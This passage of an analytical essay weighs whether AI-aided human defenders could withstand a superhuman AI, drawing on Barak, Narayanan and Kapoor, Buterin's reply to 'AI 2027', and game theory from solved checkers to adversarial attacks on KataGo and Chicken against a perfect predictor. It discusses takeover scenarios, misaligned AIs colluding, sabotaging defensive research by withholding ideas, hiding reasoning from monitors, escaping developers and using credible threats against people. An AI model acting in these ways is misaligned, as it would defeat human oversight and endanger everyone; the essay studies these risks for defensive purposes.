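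But the 70% may only reflect what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half of the events people rate at 70% really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance. Someone who can tell the two groups apart has an average error of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, so part of the 0.21 came from ignorance. *AI is not normal technology* makes this objection and expresses doubt that humans can tell how random the world is from their own failures to predict it. According to the essay, human accuracy at predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Still, a protein's structure already exists when someone predicts it, whereas an election can depend on decisions that voters haven't yet made.

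Some evidence from forecasting supports a low ceiling. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a finding that prediction markets around 2010 had errors only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports, and 6% smaller for films. Alexander thinks the models might have been close to the best possible, but leans towards expecting further progress. *AI is not normal technology* considers the prediction about forecasting all but refuted already. This seems premature, because even AI models' reported parity with the best human forecasters in July 2026 (discussed in *The copier line*, Dominus 2026) is compatible with a limit at about that level.

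The claim about persuasion depends on how much people stand to lose by being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise tests that only ask people whether they believe something, or try to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway. Such tests don't show that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, and neither do the debates that critics cite, in which an AI model was usually more persuasive than humans. Barak and Edelman doubt the power of manipulation for a similar reason, and remark that being cleverer than a dog doesn't make it easy to take its bone. But a dog can't follow an argument or fall for a false promise, so humans may be easier to manipulate.

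Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are hard to state precisely, because they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. That allowance could matter a great deal, since an AI fraudster that never gets tired could talk to a million people for months and might do enormous harm even if it were no more persuasive in any single conversation than a skilled human.

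### How these views have changed

Barak now relies less on the idea of a ceiling. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak expected AI to match humans in technical ability within two to four years and then surpass them in a growing number of areas. Barak wrote that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, but hoped that other, better-behaved AI systems would be stronger. This is consistent with the 2022 essay, which also assumed that humans would have AI tools, but the 2025 essay gives less weight to the limits of planning and more to the balance of power.

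Barak still doubted that a lack of intelligence holds attackers back. Many large attacks, including Pearl Harbor and 9/11, didn't achieve what the attackers wanted, and Barak suggested that better judgment would have led them not to attack. That may be true of those cases, but better judgment would do little to deter an attacker whose goals a successful attack would serve. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Barak saw capabilities still growing exponentially and no signs that society was getting ready. Barak doesn't withdraw the argument about long horizons in either essay.

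Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but put a clearer condition on it. In their 2025 essay, they rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems that improve themselves, and that people should take this possibility seriously. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected AI's effects on society to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by AI's capabilities.

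That limit protects people from sudden disruption at work better than it protects them from attack. A hospital has to test a new system and retrain its staff before AI changes how it treats patients, but a criminal can use the same AI at once. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for safety from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares.

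## The view that defenders' tools and numbers can make up for the gap

Even if an AI system far surpassed every unaided human, its opponents would have AI tools of their own, and probably many more people, computers and factories than it had. Someone who holds this view can accept most of what Yudkowsky expects about how capable AI will become, and deny only that the gap between an AI and a human without tools determines who would win.

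Chess shows how much a tool can do. Playing unaided, titotal could expect to score one point against Stockfish in 1.3 million games. If titotal simply copied the moves of a program 200 points weaker than Stockfish, the expected score per game would be

1/(1 + 10^(200/400)) ≈ 0.24

or about one point every four games. titotal wouldn't be contributing anything to the chess, though. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after the AI system AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer helped. What the human still does is decide which side the program plays for, and this only works if the program really tries to win.

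### Humans with short-term AI

Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay compares an AI that makes its own plans over many years with humans who use "short-term" AI. Short-term AI does work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both firms have excellent engineers, so the all-AI firm can pull ahead only through better long-range strategy, where they think extra intelligence helps least.

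It follows that humans wouldn't lose control just because a powerful AI with long-term goals existed. The AI would also have to be far more useful than AI without such goals in several important fields. Otherwise, the humans it had to defeat would have tools about as good as its own. Barak and Edelman give two reasons to doubt that it would be that much more useful. Developers may be able to take useful parts out of a long-term system and run them separately. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, for example, although it took humanity thousands of years to discover.

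Grace makes the related point that human-level capability is "a moving target". An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. Grace thinks agents would keep some advantages over people with tools. Some abilities might not exist in tool form, and an agent can keep the final goal in view at every step. An agent's abilities are also quicker to use. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than a person who can't be bothered to get out a calculator, but has no such advantage in a large financial decision, when the other person would use one. Grace therefore expects people with tools to do well at large, slow tasks such as advanced science, and agents to do better when a situation changes quickly. This exception is worrying for defenders because a cyberattack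 or a battle can involve thousands of quick decisions.

### Buterin's response to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons that spread quietly until a chemical spray triggers them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that July, and Kokotajlo (2025) republished the reply with objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin complains that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able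 to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these come to a factor of 18. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, and without immunity each case infects about 15 other people. The three measures would reduce this to

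15/18 ≈ 0.83

so each case would cause less than one new one and the outbreak would die out. With cleaner air alone, each case would still infect almost four people. The factors are rough guesses, and an engineered disease could be worse than measles. But the calculation does show that several partial defences can stop an attack that would get past any one of them.

Buterin doesn't expect humans to fare well in such a war. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. That risk would be less of a deterrent to an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon.

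Buterin makes the same argument about persuasion. He thinks a person facing an extremely persuasive AI should have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and only slightly less intelligent than the persuader, to point out the tricks. A Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone is an early example. Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult, but thinks it might be enough if the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the main decisions had them.

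### A world with many AI systems

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to produce a competitive economy much like today's, with no single system in charge. Lee points out that much useful knowledge is scattered across private databases and employees' heads, and some of it is hard to put into words. No AI could easily collect it all, so different organisations would have AI systems good at different things. This protection would weaken if most organisations used models from the same few companies, because those models would then learn much of the scattered knowledge through use.

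In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that competition matters because the harm an AI can do depends on its power relative to others. Barak's example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With its present arsenal it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak suggests using computing power as a rough measure of intelligence, and comparing how much is used for attack with how much is used for defence. If both sides' AI improves, defenders can stay ahead as long as they keep a large enough advantage in resources. How large it must be depends on whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending. The example is only partly comforting, because other countries haven't managed to disarm North Korea and it could still kill millions of people.

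Critics doubt that aided defenders can meet any of the four conditions they need to hold out. The defenders' tools must be close to the attacker's level and do what the defenders want, and the defenders must deploy them in time and act together.

### How far behind the defenders' tools are

Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. AI companies already have better models than the ones they release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic intended to keep one such model for internal use. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then its strongest model available to outsiders. It was a smaller advance than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier that year.

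By late November the gap seemed wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described the companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, and said staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. By then one of Anthropic's mathematicians had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem over 150 years old, obtained with an unreleased research version of Claude.

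Defenders who want a model that no company can withdraw or alter have to use an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* estimated a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which developers can't easily train for. Any lead from models that companies haven't released would add to these lags.

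Kokotajlo thinks a six-month gap would probably be too long once AI is speeding up its own development. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a takeover would also need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so defenders six months behind could still catch up. Whether they could depends heavily on the pace of progress. If the attacker's capability doubles every four months, defenders six months behind have tools about 2.8 times weaker (2^(6/4)). If it doubles every month, their tools are 64 times weaker.

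Whether defenders have better tools also depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. Those partners have better tools than a criminal who uses the public version, but they would have weaker tools than an unreleased model that had escaped from its developer. Only the developer would have something equally capable, and that might be another copy of the same model.

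### Whether the tools stay on the defenders' side

In a comment on Buterin's essay, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that AI would produce all the defensive technology. If the best AI systems were allied against humans, they could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or supply a version that didn't work. Kokotajlo added that in the worse ending of "AI 2027", the one Buterin criticises, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so Buterin's loyal assistants wouldn't exist.

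Davidson suggested that a company could check whether its AI was holding back by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own list. If the AI had left out a very good idea that the experts had, the company would have reason for suspicion and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what an omission meant. For example, OpenAI isn't doing everything outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, but people don't generally conclude that it is plotting to seize power. The check also works better for some tasks than for others. When a tool reports a security flaw, people can test whether the flaw is real, but it is much harder to find out whether the tool has withheld another one.

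Barak and Edelman had hoped that training on short tasks would prevent this kind of sabotage. If an AI programmer gets a separate reward for each task, training doesn't reward it for doing badly on one task to gain something later. Evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. According to Mills' sources, researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write false accounts of it for human monitors. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. A model that hides its reasoning won't necessarily help an attacker, and Anthropic still considers the risk low. But if the most capable models are also the hardest to trust, defenders may have to rely on older ones, and their tools would fall further behind.

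### Whether defences arrive in time

Yudkowsky objected to Buterin that people seldom build defences before they need them. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk some chatbot users out of delusions that the chatbots had encouraged. Barak gives the older example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. AI leaves less time for such delays. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that a model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

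Barak replies that governments can move quickly in an emergency, as they did when they imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. But those restrictions came after the disease had begun to spread, and wouldn't have helped against a weapon that killed most people within hours. Buterin concedes that many of the proposed defences are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but points out that "AI 2027" assumes AI will make everything faster. His reply works better for software, which companies can update remotely, than for air filters, which someone has to install in every building.

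Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario in which the defenders succeed. He predicted that it would run into trouble because nobody would be able to build the loyal assistants until 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone trying to build them. Both agree that slower progress would give defenders a better chance.

### Whether defenders act together

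Having many AI systems helps humans only if enough of them are on the humans' side. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make a deal with humans instead. One of them could expose the others in return for a reward, and humans' legal institutions make their promises more believable than those of fellow conspirators. Finnveden thought it less likely than not that humans would make a generous enough offer, even if one would prevent a takeover. Thane Ruthenis doubted that an offer would help, because humans couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence once it no longer needed them.

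Humans would also have to cooperate with each other. Kokotajlo points out that it wouldn't be enough for France to protect its power grid against hacking if Consensus-1 commanded the robot armies of the United States and China. In the scenario, the AI controls those armies because both governments trusted it. By then the attacker, which Kokotajlo calls "the superior player", also controls most of the resources that were supposed to favour the defenders.

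Buterin wants to prevent this by keeping police forces and other physical security under local control, so that no one AI runs them all. He also opposes racing to build a single dominant AI, even if its makers mean well. Finnveden similarly suggested that the armed forces could buy AI from several companies and use different systems in different units. Finnveden worried that all of those systems might be misaligned and collude, but an AI planning a takeover would at least have to win over the others without any of them reporting it.

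## Games in which the weaker player cannot be beaten, or gains from being weaker

A defender whose AI tools are weaker than the attacker's would still be safe in a contest that the weaker side can always hold to a draw. A careful person can do this at noughts and crosses, a tiny game, but the far larger games of checkers and Othello are also draws under perfect play. In some other games, a very capable player does worse than a less capable one would, because its opponent knows how capable it is and exploits this.

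### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to score one by one. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw by working from both ends. They built a table of 39 trillion endgame positions by recording whether each position with one piece on the board was won, lost or drawn, then doing the same for two pieces, and so on up to ten. They also searched forward from the start of the game until captures led to positions in the table, which happens fairly soon because players must capture whenever they can.

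The forward search could skip most of the possible moves. If Black opens by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13, for example, White has seven replies. The search showed that one of them, 22 to 17, leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw. White can't do better than a draw, so the search didn't have to establish whether Black wins after the other six. In the best case, shortcuts like this halve the exponent in the number of lines of play to search. With eight moves to consider at each of ten turns, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, lines of play, but a proof may need only about 8⁵, or 33,000. The whole forward search took about 10¹⁴ calculations, compared with 5 × 10²⁰ positions in the game. The project began in 1989 and at one point used more than 200 processors.

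Othello is larger still, with an estimated 10²⁸ positions. In *Othello Is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations once, and used an Othello program to estimate the result of each. Takizawa then selected 2,587 positions that would together prove the game a draw if their estimates were right. Checking them required solving about 1.5 billion later positions and searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all, and it confirmed all 2,587 estimates.

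Experts at both games had long suspected these results, but the proofs also provide a method of play. Both games are now "weakly solved", which means that a program can get at least a draw from the starting position against any opponent. In the board game Hex, by contrast, mathematicians know that the first player can always win, but nobody knows how to do it on large boards, so the result doesn't help the first player choose moves there.

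People who play without a program are in much the same position at checkers and Othello. Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and narrowly beat Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human, and it could beat people without a proof that the game was a draw. Nobody could memorize that proof, because the stored part has about ten million positions and the program often has to calculate for a couple of minutes to continue from where that part ends. The best Othello programs are superhuman too.

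A person who uses the program from the start can't lose, however intelligent the opponent is. This is much stronger protection than aided defenders usually have, because their tools have to keep up with the attacker's, while a program that plays checkers perfectly never needs an update. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who turns to the program after making a losing move. Neither program is guaranteed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, but a defender who only wants to survive doesn't need that.

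### How close chess programs are to perfect play

Nobody has solved chess, which has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, but the best programs now seem to make very few losing mistakes. *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a 2025 post by Uski on a computer chess forum, describes two 100-game matches between Stockfish 17.1 and a newer development version. Neither program had a list of prepared openings. 98% of the games were draws when each program had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, and all of them were draws when each had twice as much time.

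A hundred draws don't prove Uski's conclusion that chess is solved. If 3% of such games had a winner, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no wins in a hundred games (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Two versions of the same program may also share a weakness that neither can exploit.

Testers comparing programs therefore often start games from unbalanced openings, which give one side an advantage. The programs play each opening twice, once from each side, and the better one may win with the advantage and draw without it. Tournament checkers players similarly choose the first three moves at random because they find the ordinary starting position boring. The Stockfish team reported that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on version 17 and won four times as many of these pairs of games as it lost.

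A gap of 46 points corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. In Uski's faster match, all but two games were drawn, so the newer version scored at most 51%, which corresponds to a gap of 7 points. A rating gap measured from unbalanced openings can therefore nearly disappear in ordinary games. If Stockfish and a program rated 200 points lower were both close to perfect from the normal starting position, an amateur copying the weaker program's moves might draw nearly every game against Stockfish, instead of scoring the one point in four that the usual formula predicts.

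Correspondence chess is a good test of this because players have days for each move and most events let them use chess programs. Jef Kaan, another forum member, replied to Uski that correspondence players had already found that games at this level end in draws. Differences in human skill now rarely decide a game between two careful players with good programs.

It seems likely that even a superintelligence would mostly draw at chess against an amateur using a chess program on a good laptop, if it had to follow the rules. This is fairly strong evidence that a game can be far too complicated for people to master and still leave little to gain from extra intelligence. But chess has fixed rules and equal starting forces, and humans have had decades to perfect their tools for it. An unaided human still loses, and so would someone using a program who started with a large enough material disadvantage.

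### Beating a superhuman Go program

A program that does well against strong opponents can still lose to a weak one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a weak opponent that could beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them.

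Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo. Strong Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this one played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position and use the output, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first attack made KataGo pass too early when it was playing without looking ahead. The attack needed only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training, and the researchers stopped it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass. They then trained another attacker against the repaired version. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals,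 yet even human amateurs can beat the attacker because it isn't good at ordinary Go.

People can learn the strategy too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

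KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that looked ahead only briefly. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more thorough fixes. The researchers studied later versions of KataGo with more of this training, put another version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each one.

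| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | First ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after training on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after training on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
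| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack using a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More thinking time helped KataGo, but it still lost most games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home equipment. Training on known attacks made KataGo almost immune to them by the end of the nine-round contest, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. KataGo remained vulnerable to slightly different attacks, although a person who understands the trick can easily avoid all of them.

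A later repair looks more promising, but its test was easier. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines information from distant parts of the board more often. This network cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang's team supplied. Since KataGo also learned to handle known attacks, a better test would be whether a newly trained attacker could beat the network.

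These results refute the idea that a player with a high enough average strength must beat every weaker player. They give less reason to think that humans could do the same to a hostile AI system. The attackers could practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and KataGo didn't change in the meantime. Finding the first ring attack took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and nobody seems to have discovered it in the previous three years of people using the program. An AI company might manage something similar if one of its models escaped and it still had a copy, but it would have more trouble if the escaped model kept learning. An attacker could also use the same method to look for blind spots in the AI systems that defenders use as guards.

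### Playing Chicken against a perfect predictor

KataGo lost because it had a flaw, but the political scientist Steven Brams pointed out that even a player with perfect foresight can lose out. He called this the paradox of omniscience. Chicken is the simplest example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each must either swerve or drive on. Each driver most wants to drive on while the other swerves, and least wants a crash. In the table, 4 is a player's best result and 1 the worst, and the result for the player with foresight (the predictor) comes first.

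| | Person swerves | Person drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Predictor drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the predictor always knows what the person will do, and the person knows this. If the person is going to swerve, the predictor will drive on, because 4 is better than 3, and the person will get 2. If the person is going to drive on, the predictor will swerve, because 2 is better than 1, and the person will get 4. So the person drives on, and the predictor gets only 2. Someone who didn't know about the predictor's ability might swerve out of fear, and then the predictor would get its best result.

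This happens in few games. There are 78 different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. According to Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the person can use the predictor's ability to get their own best result at the predictor's expense in six of them, including Chicken. In two others, the person gets their second-best result, and both players miss an outcome they would each have preferred.

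A loan could have this second structure. The person would most like to lend money and be repaid, and the predictor would also prefer that to no loan. But if the person lends, the predictor does even better by keeping the money. The person therefore doesn't lend, which leaves both worse off than a repaid loan would. An AI system that wanted to trade with humans might face this problem, because humans would find it harder to trust a system clever enough to get away with breaking a promise.

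Brams proposed that the predictor can escape the paradox if the players can keep responding to each other after their first choices. Jeff Jordan argues in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) that this doesn't resolve the paradox for ordinary games, in which each player chooses once. Both can be right if changing the rules amounts to playing a different game. Brams's solution could apply to real drivers, who can often change course more than once, but not to somebody who has launched a missile.

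Foresight never hurts a player in a zero-sum game. The predictor could always ignore what it knows and play the strategy that guarantees it the value of the game, so it can't do worse by choosing the best reply to a known move. In matching pennies, it would win every round. In Chicken, the person has leverage over the predictor only because both want to avoid a crash. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* describes a contest with an alien that knows everything but can still die.

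An AI system might mind the crash less than a person would. If it had copies of itself elsewhere, it might prefer losing one copy to giving way. This would swap its 1 and its 2 in the table. Driving on would then be its best choice whatever the person did, and the person would do best to swerve. A threat that would destroy both sides therefore works only against an AI that has something to lose, and the person has to judge correctly what that is.

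### Commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling had made a more general version of this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In bargaining, a player can gain by giving up some of their own options, as long as the other side sees it happen. A driver in Chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A person facing a perfect predictor doesn't need such a display, because the predictor knows the person's decision as soon as they make it, and perhaps sooner.

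Skill at reasoning can make a threat less convincing. In one of Schelling's examples, a man knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets ten dollars. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because people are less likely to believe such a threat from someone who seems calm and sensible.

Being unable to give in can also protect someone from threats. A robber gains nothing by threatening a bank clerk who can't open the safe, if the robber knows this. Similarly, defenders who worry that an AI system might threaten or manipulate one of them could make sure that nobody can hand over control of an important system alone. None of them would need to be cleverer than the AI to do this.

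But a more intelligent player can make commitments too, and might make them sooner. If an AI system could show that its program would never back down, humans would have to choose between giving way and crashing. A program may be easier to inspect than a person's intentions, which would make the AI's commitment more believable. And if both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can prevent the crash. So the advantage comes from being able to make the first credible commitment, and the weaker side can do this only in some situations.

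### Repeated games and the cost of a bad memory

A stronger player might do better over many rounds as it learns how its opponent plays. Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet tested this idea in a 1989 paper subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak". The weaker player in their model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. The stronger player has no such limit. It can eventually move the machine from any state to any other, so it can undo the effects of a bad move.

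Under these conditions, the stronger player has a strategy that is best in the long run against every such machine. The stronger player tries different moves until it has worked out the machine's rules, then plays the best response to them. But the weaker player can anticipate this and choose a machine whose rules reward the stronger player for giving way.

In repeated Chicken, the weaker player could choose a machine that always drives on. The stronger player might crash ten times before it was sure that the machine never swerves, and after that its best reply would be to swerve every time. If we treat the ranks in the table as points, it would average

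(10 × 1 + 990 × 2)/1,000 = 1.99

points per round over 1,000 rounds, while the weaker player averaged 3.97. The crashes hardly affect the average, and the stronger player can't get more than 2 points per round from this opponent.

The model leaves out two risks that might matter in a real conflict. In a war, ten crashes could destroy both sides, so neither could risk experimenting. Humans might also respond to a first attack by shutting the AI down for good. Experimenting would then no longer be the best strategy, and an AI would have a reason to be careful even with a very simple opponent.

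Gilboa and Samet also found that the weaker player has no such power in repeated zero-sum games. Once an opponent with unlimited memory has worked out a machine's rules, the opponent can hold the machine to the payoff it could guarantee if its moves were known in advance. In matching pennies, the machine would eventually lose every round.

No real opponent has unlimited memory. Elchanan Ben-Porath's 1993 paper on repeated games models players as finite automata, whose memory is limited by their number of states. In zero-sum games, the player with more states gains a substantial lasting advantage only if its number of states is exponentially larger than the other's. Having ten or a thousand times as many makes almost no difference when both machines are large.

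Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the weaker player tosses a coin 1,000 times, writes down the results, and plays through the list over and over. Its opponent is a machine with *m* states that somebody built without seeing the list. Each time the list starts again, the machine must be in one of those *m* states. From any particular state, each of its guesses has a 50% chance of being right on a random list. A standard bound on runs of luck puts the chance that at least 60% of its 1,000 guesses are right at no more than

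*e*^(−2 × 0.1² × 1,000) = *e*^(−20) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

The chance that any of the *m* states would lead to such a good run is at most *m* times this. With a million states, that is at most 0.2%. With a list of 10,000 tosses, the bound for a single state is *e*^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, and no one could build a machine with enough states to make *m* times that bound large.

A security guard could toss a coin to draw up a list of patrols. A burglar who watched the building for months might have a much better memory than the guard and still be unable to predict the next patrol. The method would fail if the burglar could steal the list, or if the guard made it up without tossing a coin. It also guarantees the guard only the value of the game, so if there are too few guards to cover the building, even the best schedule will leave the burglar with a good chance of success.

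### Reading the opponent's program

The advantage can shift to the weaker player if it is the one that can predict its opponent. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (Klimenko and Klimenko, 2020) considers programs that receive each other's code before they play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no program can beat every opponent that can read its code. An opponent can run the program, see that it will play rock, and play paper. The same reasoning applies to any game in which every strategy loses to some other strategy.

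This rules out a program that beats every opponent, but a program could still beat every opponent humans can build. To use the method, humans would need enough computing power to run the AI's program before it acted. They would also have to keep the AI from reading their own program, or it could use the same method against them. If each program runs the other to predict its move, neither may ever finish.

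In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) proves that a superhuman general AI can't exist if three assumptions hold. The first, "Access", is that a human player can read the AI's program and so knows its strategy. The second, "Rationality", is that the human always chooses the best reply to that strategy. The third, "Freedom of the Mind", is that the AI can't copy the human's brain and use it to predict what the human will do.

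The result also depends on how Ismail defines "superhuman". The AI must outperform the human in at least one game and not be outperformed in any. It outperforms the human if its expected payoff is higher when they play a game repeatedly and alternate roles. Its strategy must also be at least average by the standards of human experts. To prove that no AI can meet all these conditions, Ismail needs only one game in which it fails.

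In the centipede game, two players take turns, and the total money grows as long as neither stops. Suppose there are ten steps. At step *k*, the player whose turn it is can either stop, taking *k* + 1 dollars and leaving *k* − 1 for the other, or let the game continue. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 dollars and the second gets 10.

At step 10, the second player does better by stopping for 11 dollars than by going on for 10. Knowing this, the first player should stop at step 9, to get 10 dollars instead of 9. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies at every earlier step, so the first player should stop at once, taking 2 dollars and leaving the second player nothing. In experiments with long games of this kind, people usually let the game go on and earn much more. An AI that nearly always stopped at once would therefore do worse than the human average, and by Ismail's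 definition it wouldn't be superhuman.

If the AI lets the game go on, a human who knows its plan can stop one step before it. Suppose the AI moves first and plans to stop at step 7. The human stops at step 6 and gets 7 dollars to the AI's 5. If they swap roles and the AI plans to stop at step 8, the human stops at step 7 and gets 8 dollars to the AI's 6. The human gets more in both roles, so the AI again fails to be superhuman.

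An AI that cares only about its own money can be outperformed in this sense and still do well. In the first of these games it gets 5 dollars, more than the 2 it would have got by stopping at once. The result also doesn't show that humans could stop the AI from doing something they didn't want.

The theorem also requires that the human can read the AI's strategy. Ismail accepts that without access to the program, the human would have to guess when the AI will stop and might guess wrong, so a superhuman AI would be possible. Even with access, working out the best reply could be extremely hard. Someone with all of Stockfish's code can copy its moves but can't tell from the code how to beat it. The attack on KataGo is the closest thing to a practical example, and it needed a lot of computing to find one good strategy against a program that stayed the same.

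Ismail recommends making AI research widely accessible and banning AI systems from accessing human brains. The ban might not keep people unpredictable, because an AI could learn a lot about their behavior from what they write and do. Open access would also let people who want to misuse an AI system study it.

Reading the AI's strategy doesn't always help the human. Suppose the two are playing Chicken, and the AI is programmed to drive on whatever happens. A human who reads the program and chooses the best reply has to swerve, and gets 2 while the AI gets 4. The human is then in the same position as Brams's predictor. Ismail's proof still holds, because it needs only one game in which the human comes out ahead. But in this game the human would have done better to commit to driving on before the AI settled its strategy, and to make sure the AI knew.

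## How large a material handicap greater skill can overcome

In many conflicts the less skilled player has more resources, but no guaranteed draw and no useful threat. Chess players can measure how much the extra resources help by playing odds games, in which the more skilled player starts with less material. If the two sides then score about equally, the missing material is worth roughly as much as the difference in skill.

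### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, the blogger rated about 1100, tried this against Stockfish on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish played at the site's strongest setting, with one second to think per move. Without its queen, it won only one game out of ten. Without its two bishops, it won two games and lost two. But when only a rook was missing, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played roughly 30 more before winning one. That is a success rate of about 2%.

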